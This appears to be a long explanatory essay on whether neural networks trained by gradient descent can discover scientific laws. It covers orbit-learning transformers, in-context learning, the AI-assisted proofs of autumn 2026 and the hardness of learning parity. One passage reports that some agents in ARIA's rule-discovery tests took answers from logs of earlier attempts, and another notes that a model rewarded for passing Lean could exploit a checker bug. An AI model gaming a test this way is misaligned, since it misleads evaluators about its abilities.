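They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though all three models could have recited Newton's law on request. The difficulty was in recognising that the law applied. (Current models are much stronger than these three.)

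### From ellipses to forces

Networks can do better on orbits with more help. As Vafa and colleagues point out, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for much weaker assumptions that would be enough. They kept the transformer and gradient descent but changed how the network received the data.

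Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own randomly initialised representation. Neighbouring bins therefore had no more in common at the start of training than distant ones. The model lacked what Liu and colleagues call spatial smoothness, the assumption that nearby positions have similar representations. When they tried to recover the true coordinates from the trained network's representations with a linear fit, they got an R² of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect fit. That is too crude for calculating distances, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Using fewer bins helped, and using the coordinates themselves as inputs removed the problem.

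Raw coordinates caused a different problem. Each predicted position became an input for the next prediction, so small errors built up until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. They call this spatial stability. Raw coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data. Bins could predict better when data were plentiful and no noise was added, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

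After these two repairs the network predicted orbits accurately, but it still did so in Kepler's way. Its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse much more precisely than the force. A Newtonian solution appeared only when Liu and colleagues also limited how far back the network could look, an assumption they call temporal locality. In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

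Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its x coordinate is now 1 and was 0.9801 one step ago. If the planet continued in a straight line, its next x coordinate would be 1.0199. Gravity reduces this by 0.04 to 0.9799, close to the true value of 0.9801. A network given both positions only needs to add the effect of the acceleration, which depends on the current position alone.

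Liu and colleagues then measured how well a weighted sum of the network's activations could reproduce the force and the parameters of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | Best R² for force | Best R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The fix is real, but narrower than the title *From Kepler to Newton* suggests. The force shows up clearly with two positions because, by the formula above, anyone with both positions and an accurate prediction can get the acceleration by simple arithmetic. The measurement also cannot show that the network uses the force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which Vafa's network had to output forces, and their network never produced an equation. Their task was also easier, with one planet at a time and the same sun in every system, so the network had no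 masses to work out.

Liu and colleagues describe their three assumptions as simple and general, which seems right for smoothness and stability. The third, the limit of two positions, came from knowing the form of Newton's equations. Nobody would have chosen it by trying to reduce prediction error, because networks given more of the past predicted better.

That last result matters for Togelius's argument because an evolutionary algorithm scored on prediction accuracy would also favour the ellipse over the force. In this experiment, the loss and the inputs kept the model from learning Newton's law, and both are the same whichever method adjusts the weights.

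### Models trained on old texts

A language model might also arrive at a law by reasoning, as a physicist does. This is hard to test because modern models are trained on textbooks that already contain the known laws. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911, to see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes assessing AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

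Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally incapable of discovering a law of physics. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, he says, so he must have reached it by abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. This is close to Togelius's view that people have to invent theories, but Zahavy proposes a different remedy. He wants models that also learn from images and other senses and can simulate the physical world consistently, and his proposal doesn't require giving up gradient descent.

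"Structurally incapable" is a strong claim, and some evidence from mathematics already counts against it. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not simply search by brute force, though he adds that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports his comments in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a survey of these efforts in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

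The historical models have had little success so far. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model mostly failed and often only imitated the language of the period. However, one of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is not far from the idea of light quanta.

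Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* presents it as one of several such "vintage" models. Its makers hoped to see whether it could predict later science, but Zhang Jiaxin reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later text can get into the training data because old documents often carry the wrong date and newer text gets mixed in when people digitise them. Hla had similar trouble. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version built on a stricter base model, because the standard one was trained on some data from after 1900.

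Leaks like these make successes hard to trust, and failures are hard to interpret because the models are small and trained on relatively little text. The model on Hla's model card has 3.3 billion weights, and talkie's training text is less than 2% of the 15 trillion tokens in the first stage of K2-Horizon's training. Models of this size do badly at many things that larger models trained the same way do well.

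Invented physics avoids both problems, since no text can give away the answer and researchers can test the strongest models available. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) has models work out the rules of an unfamiliar physics, state them, make predictions and review the results. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests whether AI agents can discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. But in early runs, when logs from previous attempts were visible, some agents tried to get the answer from them instead of working out the rules.

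## What a trained network can do that its training rule does not

If a trained network can invent and test hypotheses while its weights stay fixed, the last step of Togelius's argument fails, even if he is right about training.

### Two levels of learning

A model with a single weight is enough to separate the training from what the trained model then does. Its input is a small task made up of two solved examples and a question. Every task has its own rule of the form y = ax, and the model never sees a. The examples are always at x = 1 and x = 2, and the question is at x = 3. The model computes

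answer = η × (1 × y₁ + 2 × y₂) × 3

where y₁ and y₂ are the solutions to the two examples and η is the weight.

The outer process is gradient descent on η. In a task with a = 3, the solutions are 3 and 6, so the model answers 45η, and the right answer is 9. The slope of the loss is negative when η is below 0.2 and positive when it is above. With a = −2, the model answers −30η and the right answer is −6, so the slope again changes sign at 0.2. Gradient descent therefore moves η towards 0.2 for any nonzero a, and training ends there.

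The inner procedure is what the model does with η fixed. Given the solutions 7 and 14 for x = 1 and x = 2, from the rule y = 7x, which never came up in training, the model correctly answers 0.2 × 35 × 3 = 21 for x = 3. No weight in the model equals 7. The model computes that number as 0.2 × 35 during the calculation and does not keep it for the next task.

This inner procedure is one step of gradient descent, starting from zero with a step size of 0.2, on the two examples in the input. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified attention layer can do the same calculation. (Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in its input.) When they trained such layers on tasks of this kind, the layers learned to do very nearly the same calculation.

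So far this only moves the induction to another level, because the toy model still generalises from observations and its designer built in the assumption that every rule is a straight line through zero. But the example does show that what the system can work out is different from what training stores in the weights.

### Learning from examples in the input

Large language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The training text may have contained the task, so it is hard to tell how much of this in-context learning is new. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a transformer from scratch only on numbers.

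Each prompt was a list of points, each with 20 coordinates and a value. A hidden rule, different for every prompt, gave the value as a weighted sum of the coordinates. The network had to predict each value from that point's coordinates and the earlier points and their values. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, which covered 32 million rules. The test used new rules and measured error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

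After 40 examples, the network's error was below 0.001. If it had memorised all 32 million rules and used the one closest to the new rule, its error would have been about 0.2, so it must have been fitting a new rule to the examples. Its errors closely followed those of least squares, the standard method for this problem.

Networks don't always learn such a general procedure. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2025), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and found four procedures. Some networks compared the sequence with processes memorized during training, while others estimated the statistics from the sequence alone, and either kind could use counts of single symbols or of pairs. The number of different processes in the training data and the length of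 training both affected which procedure a network used.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that a network trained on tasks with little variety may learn a general procedure at first, but later lose it and rely on the tasks it has memorised. More variety delays this change.

Lake and Baroni (2023) used varied tasks to answer a 1988 objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks could not explain why someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* tests this with an invented language, in which "dax" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a yellow one. The learner has to work out from examples that "fep" means "three times" and that "blicket" puts the second item between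 two copies of the first. It then has to interpret "zup blicket lug" as yellow, blue, yellow, although it has only seen "zup" alone.

Lake and Baroni showed 25 people 14 examples from an invented language, then tested them on ten new instructions. The participants got 80.7% right. A transformer that had practised on many other invented languages, each with its own meanings, got 82.4%. The network was small, and gradient descent had set all its weights. But it failed on outputs longer than those it had practised on and on more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni had also designed the practice so that the network could succeed only by recombining words, which was similar to the physicist's help in fitting F = ma.

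### Rewarding written trial and error

A network that answers in a single pass can only do as many steps as it has layers. Writing removes that limit, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. A model can write down a guess, derive a consequence, notice that the consequence is false and try another guess, without any change to its weights. (Intermediate steps also help training itself, and can make parity functions learnable.)

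Next-word prediction gives a model some examples of people checking their work, but people rarely publish their failed attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers makes checking more common. As a made-up example, suppose a model checks its work in 20% of its attempts, and gets the right answer in 60% of those and 30% of the rest. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.36. Attempts with a check score 0.24 above that on average, and those without score 0.06 below it. The update therefore makes checking more likely, although the verifier scores only final answers and nobody told the model to check.

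The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this on a large scale in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for following a format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses also grew longer, and it reconsidered its approach more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use successful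 lines of reasoning they could already produce.

Raising the accuracy of each step greatly improves a model's chance of completing a long argument. A model that gets each step right half the time can in principle complete a 20-step argument, but it does so only about once in a million attempts. A model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 82% of the time.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI systems could sustain much longer arguments. Their makers checked many of the results in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. These systems contained much more than a trained network.

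In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of running time for a single agent, to find a case where they do when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Verification in Lean took another 17 hours.

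On 26 October the company announced a construction of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November. The construction is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

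For this problem, the committee found the proof's validity easy to establish because a computer could check it. It was harder to determine whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem was at first a bit too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The large language model produced the construction, Lean checked the proof, and people decided whether the definitions captured the right concept.

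The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's model Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof.

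Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and had guided Claude to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. His main example is Claude's suggestion about theta lifts, which carry information between different kinds of mathematical object. The argument needed a chain of these lifts, and Claude proposed making the chain as long as the square root of the number of terms under study.

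Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic had an earlier result with less expert steering in August, when Claude found a new theorem about the same function as a by-product of trying to settle the hypothesis itself. According to the paper on that theorem, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic says Claude recommended having a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of the company's mathematicians then examined them.

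### Dividing the credit

Gradient descent produced the weights that generated the proposals about which approach to try, which intermediate result to aim for, and how to write it in Lean. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. If they did here, gradient descent did none of the searching on these particular problems, though it had earlier produced a system that could search.

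The search involved many attempts, most of which presumably failed. In the Navier–Stokes case, thousands of agents worked in parallel, and in the Riemann case, one mathematician worked with Claude for months.

A proof on this scale would not be credible without Lean, although Lean contributed none of the ideas. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a real example of the difference checking makes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

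Lean itself needs checking, because it had a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through, and a model rewarded for passing the check might find another. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also ran the Riemann proof through two checkers that have been proved unable to accept a false proof. Even a valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written version.

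With those qualifications, the proofs are strong evidence against the last step of Togelius's argument. Claude's proposal about the chain of theta lifts was a conjecture in the ordinary sense, and the proof could have failed because of it. The learning rule may well be inductive, but the system it produced, together with a checker, can invent steps and test whether they work.

Physics is harder in that Lean can check a proposed step immediately and with near certainty, while testing a proposed law of nature requires measurements, and many different laws fit the same measurements. These proofs therefore don't show whether such a system could have discovered F = ma from data.

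### New concepts or new combinations?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold, with some support, that the models only recombine what people already knew. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof appears, on very early analysis, to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large fields that people built. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction, so a reader who doesn't know that work will overestimate how much of the result is new.

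But combining old ideas can be the hard part. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Williams (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and thinks the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. After AI disproved an Erdős conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

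One workable test for a new concept is whether mathematicians find a definition from one of these proofs useful for other problems. The Riemann proof is too recent to be tested this way. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". The sceptic's position will be hard to maintain if people eventually extract a new idea from the proof and use it. If the proof turns out to be an enormous assembly of known techniques, the sceptic will have a point about concepts, though not about the ability to form and test hypotheses.

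### Uneven reliability

Skill at proving theorems may not carry over to other work. Williams raises the possibility that AI models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A model can also be unreliable at things it is able to do. Suppose that one answers 95% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 80% when it has to be right every time, over repeated tries and reworded versions of each question. (These numbers are made up.)

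If the model lacked the relevant knowledge, it would fail the same questions every time, and requiring consistent answers would lower its score only a little. A drop of this size would mean that it got many questions right on one occasion and wrong on another. That would count against the view that it has a firm grasp of the concepts involved, since a small change of wording shouldn't matter to someone who does. It would also be a different weakness from the one Togelius described, because a system that usually finds the answer must be able to find it.

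Inconsistency matters less where something can catch the mistakes. Lean checks formal proofs, but most work, including much of mathematics, has no comparable checker. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes how he supervises models in his mathematical research. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find errors in it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive.

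## Problems in which the gradient carries almost no information

Mathematicians have proved that gradient descent fails on certain problems, and the proofs don't depend on any theory of knowledge. In these problems, a nearly right guess can score no better than chance, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to improve it.

### Parity

The standard example is the parity function. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of some of them. The learner is given labeled examples and must identify which bits are in the product.

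Suppose there are three bits and all of them count. A learner that has found two of the three might guess x₁x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label x₁x₂x₃ | Guess x₁x₂ | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
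| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

The guess is right half the time, no better than a guess that contains none of the correct bits. The same is true at any size. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accuracy of a guessed set of bits doesn't reveal which of its members are correct unless the whole set is. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, and only one scores above chance.

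Yet Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, learns parity easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if the label depends on bit xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then shows whether the sum of sᵢ over the bits equal to −1 is even (label +1) or odd (label −1). Suppose there are three bits. If only x₁ and x₂ are −1 and the label is +1, then s₁ + s₂ is even. If only x₂ and x₃ are −1 and the label is −1, then s₂ + s₃ is odd. If only x₃ is −1 and the label is +1, then s₃ = 0. Together these give s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 1, so the label is x₁x₂. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of bits, and 100 bits take only a little over 100 random examples.

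A single wrong label can ruin the method's answer. If even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, nobody knows a fast way to learn parities, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that none exists.

### What averages can reveal

Elimination uses individual examples, whereas gradient descent uses averages over many of them. The computer scientist Michael Kearns invented a framework for studying learners that use averages. Such a learner has no access to individual examples and instead makes statistical queries. In each query, it specifies a quantity that depends on an example and its label, and it receives the approximate average of that quantity over all the data. For example, a query can return roughly how often x₁ equals the label. A query can also return the approximate average slope of the loss with respect to a weight, so a series of statistical queries can model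 gradient descent on the whole dataset.

In 1998 Kearns proved that any such learner needs exponentially many queries to learn some parities. The argument is short. Over random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so the correlation between them is zero. The answer to a query depends on the secret parity p only through the correlation between p and some function h, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, h cannot correlate strongly with many of them:

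sum over all parities p of (average of h × p)² ≤ 1

Suppose the answers are accurate to within 0.001. At most a million parities can have a correlation with h larger than 0.001, and the answer may be the same for all the rest, so a query may rule out only a million parities. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ parities, so a learner may need about a billion queries to find the right one, and each extra bit doubles that number.

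Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, identify two gaps between this bound and real training. The bound allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, but the numerical errors in a computed gradient aren't chosen to mislead. The bound also shows only that every learner fails on some parity, which could be a different one for each learner. In practice, ordinary training fails even on a specific parity known in advance, the product of all the bits.

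The worst-case bound cannot extend to a fixed parity for every possible learner, because a program that always outputs the product of all the bits "learns" that parity without any data. A proof about a fixed parity therefore has to specify the network and the training method.

### A proof for one kind of network

Shoshani and Shamir chose a network with one hidden layer of standard units, called ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can represent a parity of k bits exactly with k + 1 hidden units. For three bits, let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and write [z] for z if it is positive and 0 if not. Then four units are enough:

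output = [4 − s] − 4[2 − s] + 8[−s] − 12[−2 − s]

If all three bits are +1, s is 3 and the output is 1. If one bit is −1, s is 1 and the output is 3 − 4 = −1. Two negative bits give 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, and three give 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1.

The question is whether training finds such weights. The training method in the proof is noisy gradient descent. The weights start at random values with standard deviation σ, and each step follows the exact gradient with step size η, then adds fresh random noise, also with standard deviation σ. The loss is minus the average of output × label, which is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one. Let d be the number of input bits, k the number that count, n the number of hidden units and T the number of steps. If d is at least 30 and

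k ≥ 72 × the larger of ln(6ndσ) and ln(5ndσ²(T + 1))

then the final loss is within e^(−k/18) of 0, with probability at least

1 − (η√T / 2σ + T + 2) × e^(−k/18)

With 2,000 input bits, 1,000 hidden units, σ = 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem applies to every parity of at least 1,493 bits, and the loss ends up within 10⁻³⁶ of 0. Ordinary training fails on much smaller parities, so the theorem establishes the kind of failure that people observe but not the parity size at which it begins.

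The proof shows that the gradient is usually tiny. The slope for a hidden unit's weights depends on how the label correlates with whether the unit is active. For randomly chosen weights, the average square of that correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), where k is the number of relevant bits. With 100 relevant bits, the typical correlation is less than 0.00001. The added noise swamps slopes this small, so the weights wander almost as if there were no gradient. Larger slopes exist, for example around a unit with equal weights on exactly the relevant bits, but a random walk is extremely unlikely to reach them in any practical number of steps.

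The noise is the least realistic assumption. At every step it is as large as the starting weights, whereas the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent comes only from sampling the data. Shoshani and Shamir need it because their proof requires the weights to stay spread equally in all directions. For the more usual squared loss, they proved failure only for a network with a single hidden unit. They conjecture, but do not prove, that ordinary training also fails for an extremely broad class of networks.

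### Networks designed to succeed

The conjecture cannot hold for every network. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent on a network built for the purpose can imitate any algorithm that learns from random examples, including Gaussian elimination.

Their result depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradient. Suppose it rounds each slope to about the nearest multiple of ρ and averages b examples at each step. Changing one example shifts the average by about 1/b. If the rounding is finer than that, the average still contains traces of individual examples, and a suitable network can extract one of those examples. Abbe and colleagues require b × ρ to be less than 1/8. If b is much larger than 1/ρ², the average is so close to its value over all the data that the learner can do no more than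 it could with statistical queries. With ρ = 0.001, gradient descent has its full power for batches of fewer than 125 examples and only the power of statistical queries for batches well above a million. The theory doesn't settle what happens between those sizes.

Whether gradient descent can learn parity therefore depends on the network. But the networks in this proof are very contrived. Their wiring already contains the algorithm they imitate, such as Gaussian elimination, so the designer has to know that algorithm beforehand. The weight updates store examples and drive the computation forward.

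### Small parities

Ordinary networks can learn parities in which only a few bits count. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones, varying the batch size, the loss and the distribution of starting weights. For every combination, at least one of the four step sizes they tried brought at least a fifth of the runs to 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. For comparison, there are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30. If n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant bits, the number of steps on these small problems grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the best that any statistical query learner can do. On longer strings, the number of steps grew faster.

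Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose suddenly. Two results suggest that this was not a blind search that eventually got lucky, though it looks like one. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

A small example shows how a network can make progress while its accuracy stays flat. Suppose the input is five bits, each +1 or −1, the label is x₁x₂, and a hidden unit is active whenever the sum of the bits is positive. The first update to each bit's weight is proportional to the average of label × bit over all inputs, with inputs that don't activate the unit counted as zero. For x₁, label × bit is x₂, because x₁ × x₁ = 1, and the average is 3/16. For x₃, it is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −1/16. The first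 step therefore moves the weights on x₁ and x₂ three times as far as the others, although this progress doesn't show up in the accuracy.

A guess that includes only some of the relevant bits predicts their parity no better than chance. A hidden unit can still correlate slightly with the answer, because it doesn't have to compute the parity of a particular set of bits. As the number of relevant bits grows, the useful differences between the slopes become tiny. This is why the same networks can learn a parity of four bits in minutes but make no progress on a parity of 50.

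### Training on intermediate steps

The difficulty largely disappears if the training data include intermediate results. A parity of eight bits can be computed as four products of two bits, then two products of those, then one. If the data give the value of each product, the learner only has to find which two earlier values produce each one. Among 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs, compared with about 10²⁹ sets of 50. Finding each correct pair also improves the score by itself.

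In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved this for transformers. Their training procedure first shows all the intermediate products, then hides them one level at a time. Learning a parity of k bits takes log₂ k stages of one gradient step each, so 64 relevant bits take six steps. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the string. The trained network does all the steps internally and gives the answer in a single pass. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki had earlier proved that, without intermediate results, training with polynomially many examples and approximate gradients cannot do noticeably better than chance.

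Huang and colleagues made their transformer much simpler than a real one. A fixed component multiplies the two bits the network selects, and the attention mask matches the levels of the calculation, so the network mainly has to learn which bits to select. The intermediate results also reveal much about which bits are relevant, because each one is a product of relevant bits only, and someone who already knew the answer had to write them.

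Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion about errors on new inputs. Their upper limit on the error grows linearly with the number of bits when the network writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially when it doesn't. This is weaker evidence, because an upper limit can grow without the error growing. They also assume an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights in flat regions of the loss, and don't analyse gradient descent.

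Training on correct intermediate steps does not always make a function easy to learn. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen et al., 2026) studies functions that apply a simple threshold rule repeatedly. These functions are easy to learn from the steps of a single source. With two sources that reach the same answers by different correct steps, learning can be as hard as breaking widely trusted cryptographic assumptions, even if every example names its source. This happens when the assignment of inputs to sources follows a pattern that is hard to learn. A learner that can choose which source to ask about an input avoids the problem. So how people select and tidy worked solutions can matter as much as whether the solutions are correct.

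### Flat places in the loss

Gradient descent can stall at a bad local minimum or at a saddle point, because the slope is zero at both. At a bad local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, though better weights exist elsewhere. At a saddle point, some small change does lower the loss. The earlier two-weight network was at a saddle point when both weights were zero. Moving both to 0.1 would have lowered its loss from 18 to about 17.88.

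In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues asked which of these obstacles makes parity hard. They studied tree tensor networks, in which each node multiplies its inputs together in adjustable combinations and passes the result up the tree. These networks can represent any parity, so Kearns's bound applies to them as it does to ordinary networks.

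A proof checked in Lean shows that these networks have no bad local minima for any function they can represent, provided that the weights are the smallest that produce the network's current output. A network that starts in that condition stays in it if the training steps are very small. Even without the condition, there is always a path to a lower loss that never goes uphill.

The obstacle they found instead is a very flat saddle point. At this point every adjustable number in the network is ½. If the weights move a short distance r away from it, in any direction, the loss falls by at most a constant times

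r^(n/2 + 1)

where n is the number of bits. For 32 bits and a move of 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. A way down exists, but the slope along it is too small to be of much use. Furman and colleagues describe the network at this point as having learned parity halfway, which seems generous, since it gives the same output for every input.

The result shows that a network can have no bad local minima and still be hard to train, because gradient descent may not find a way down in a reasonable time. It doesn't prove that training usually gets stuck near this saddle point, and some ordinary neural networks do have bad local minima.

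### The same limit applies to evolution

Evolution can't learn parity either, at least in the best-known mathematical model of what it can learn, though Togelius expected it to learn some things that gradient descent probably can't. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats an organism as a function that turns conditions into responses. The organism's performance is the average of its response times the ideal response, each +1 or −1. Each generation tries a limited number of variants, and selection acts only on their performance over a limited number of experiences. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any of them from any starting point, without needing exponentially many variants or generations.

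Some classes are evolvable. Suppose the ideal response is +1 only if conditions x₁ and x₄ both hold, and each condition holds half the time. An organism that responds to x₁ alone is right three times out of four and has a performance of 0.5, while one that responds to the irrelevant x₂ has a performance of 0. Selection can therefore favour the organism that responds to x₁. Valiant proved that evolution can learn such rules by adding, removing or swapping one condition at a time, with about n² possible mutations for n conditions.

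For parity, a half-right organism has a performance of 0, like every other incorrect one. Valiant showed that evolving an unknown parity requires either exponentially many generations or an exponentially large population.

Selection, like gradient descent, works by a kind of statistical query, because performance is an average over many experiences. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) summarises Vitaly Feldman's 2008 theorem that evolution in Valiant's model can learn exactly what a learner can find out from correlational statistical queries. These are a restricted form of Kearns's queries, in which the learner may ask only how well the ideal response correlates with some function of the conditions.

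The equivalence changes if performance is defined differently. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) allows responses to take any value between −1 and 1 and measures performance by squared error. Evolution can then learn everything that unrestricted statistical queries can over a known distribution of inputs, but it still cannot learn parities. Feldman's general method for building such evolutionary algorithms repeatedly moves the current function a little closer to the target, and he notes that the method is closely related to a form of gradient descent.

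Valiant notes that practical evolutionary algorithms may do things the model leaves out, such as choosing mutations according to the current inputs, acting on exponentially small improvements or starting from a fixed design. An algorithm that used individual examples in this way could in principle escape the limit, just as gradient descent can with a contrived network. The model may also be too strict. Kanade reports that if evolution has to succeed on every distribution of inputs, it cannot learn even simple rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. So the theorem shows that replacing the gradient with mutation and a total score doesn't solve the problem of learning parity, but not that every evolutionary algorithm is as limited as gradient descent on every task.

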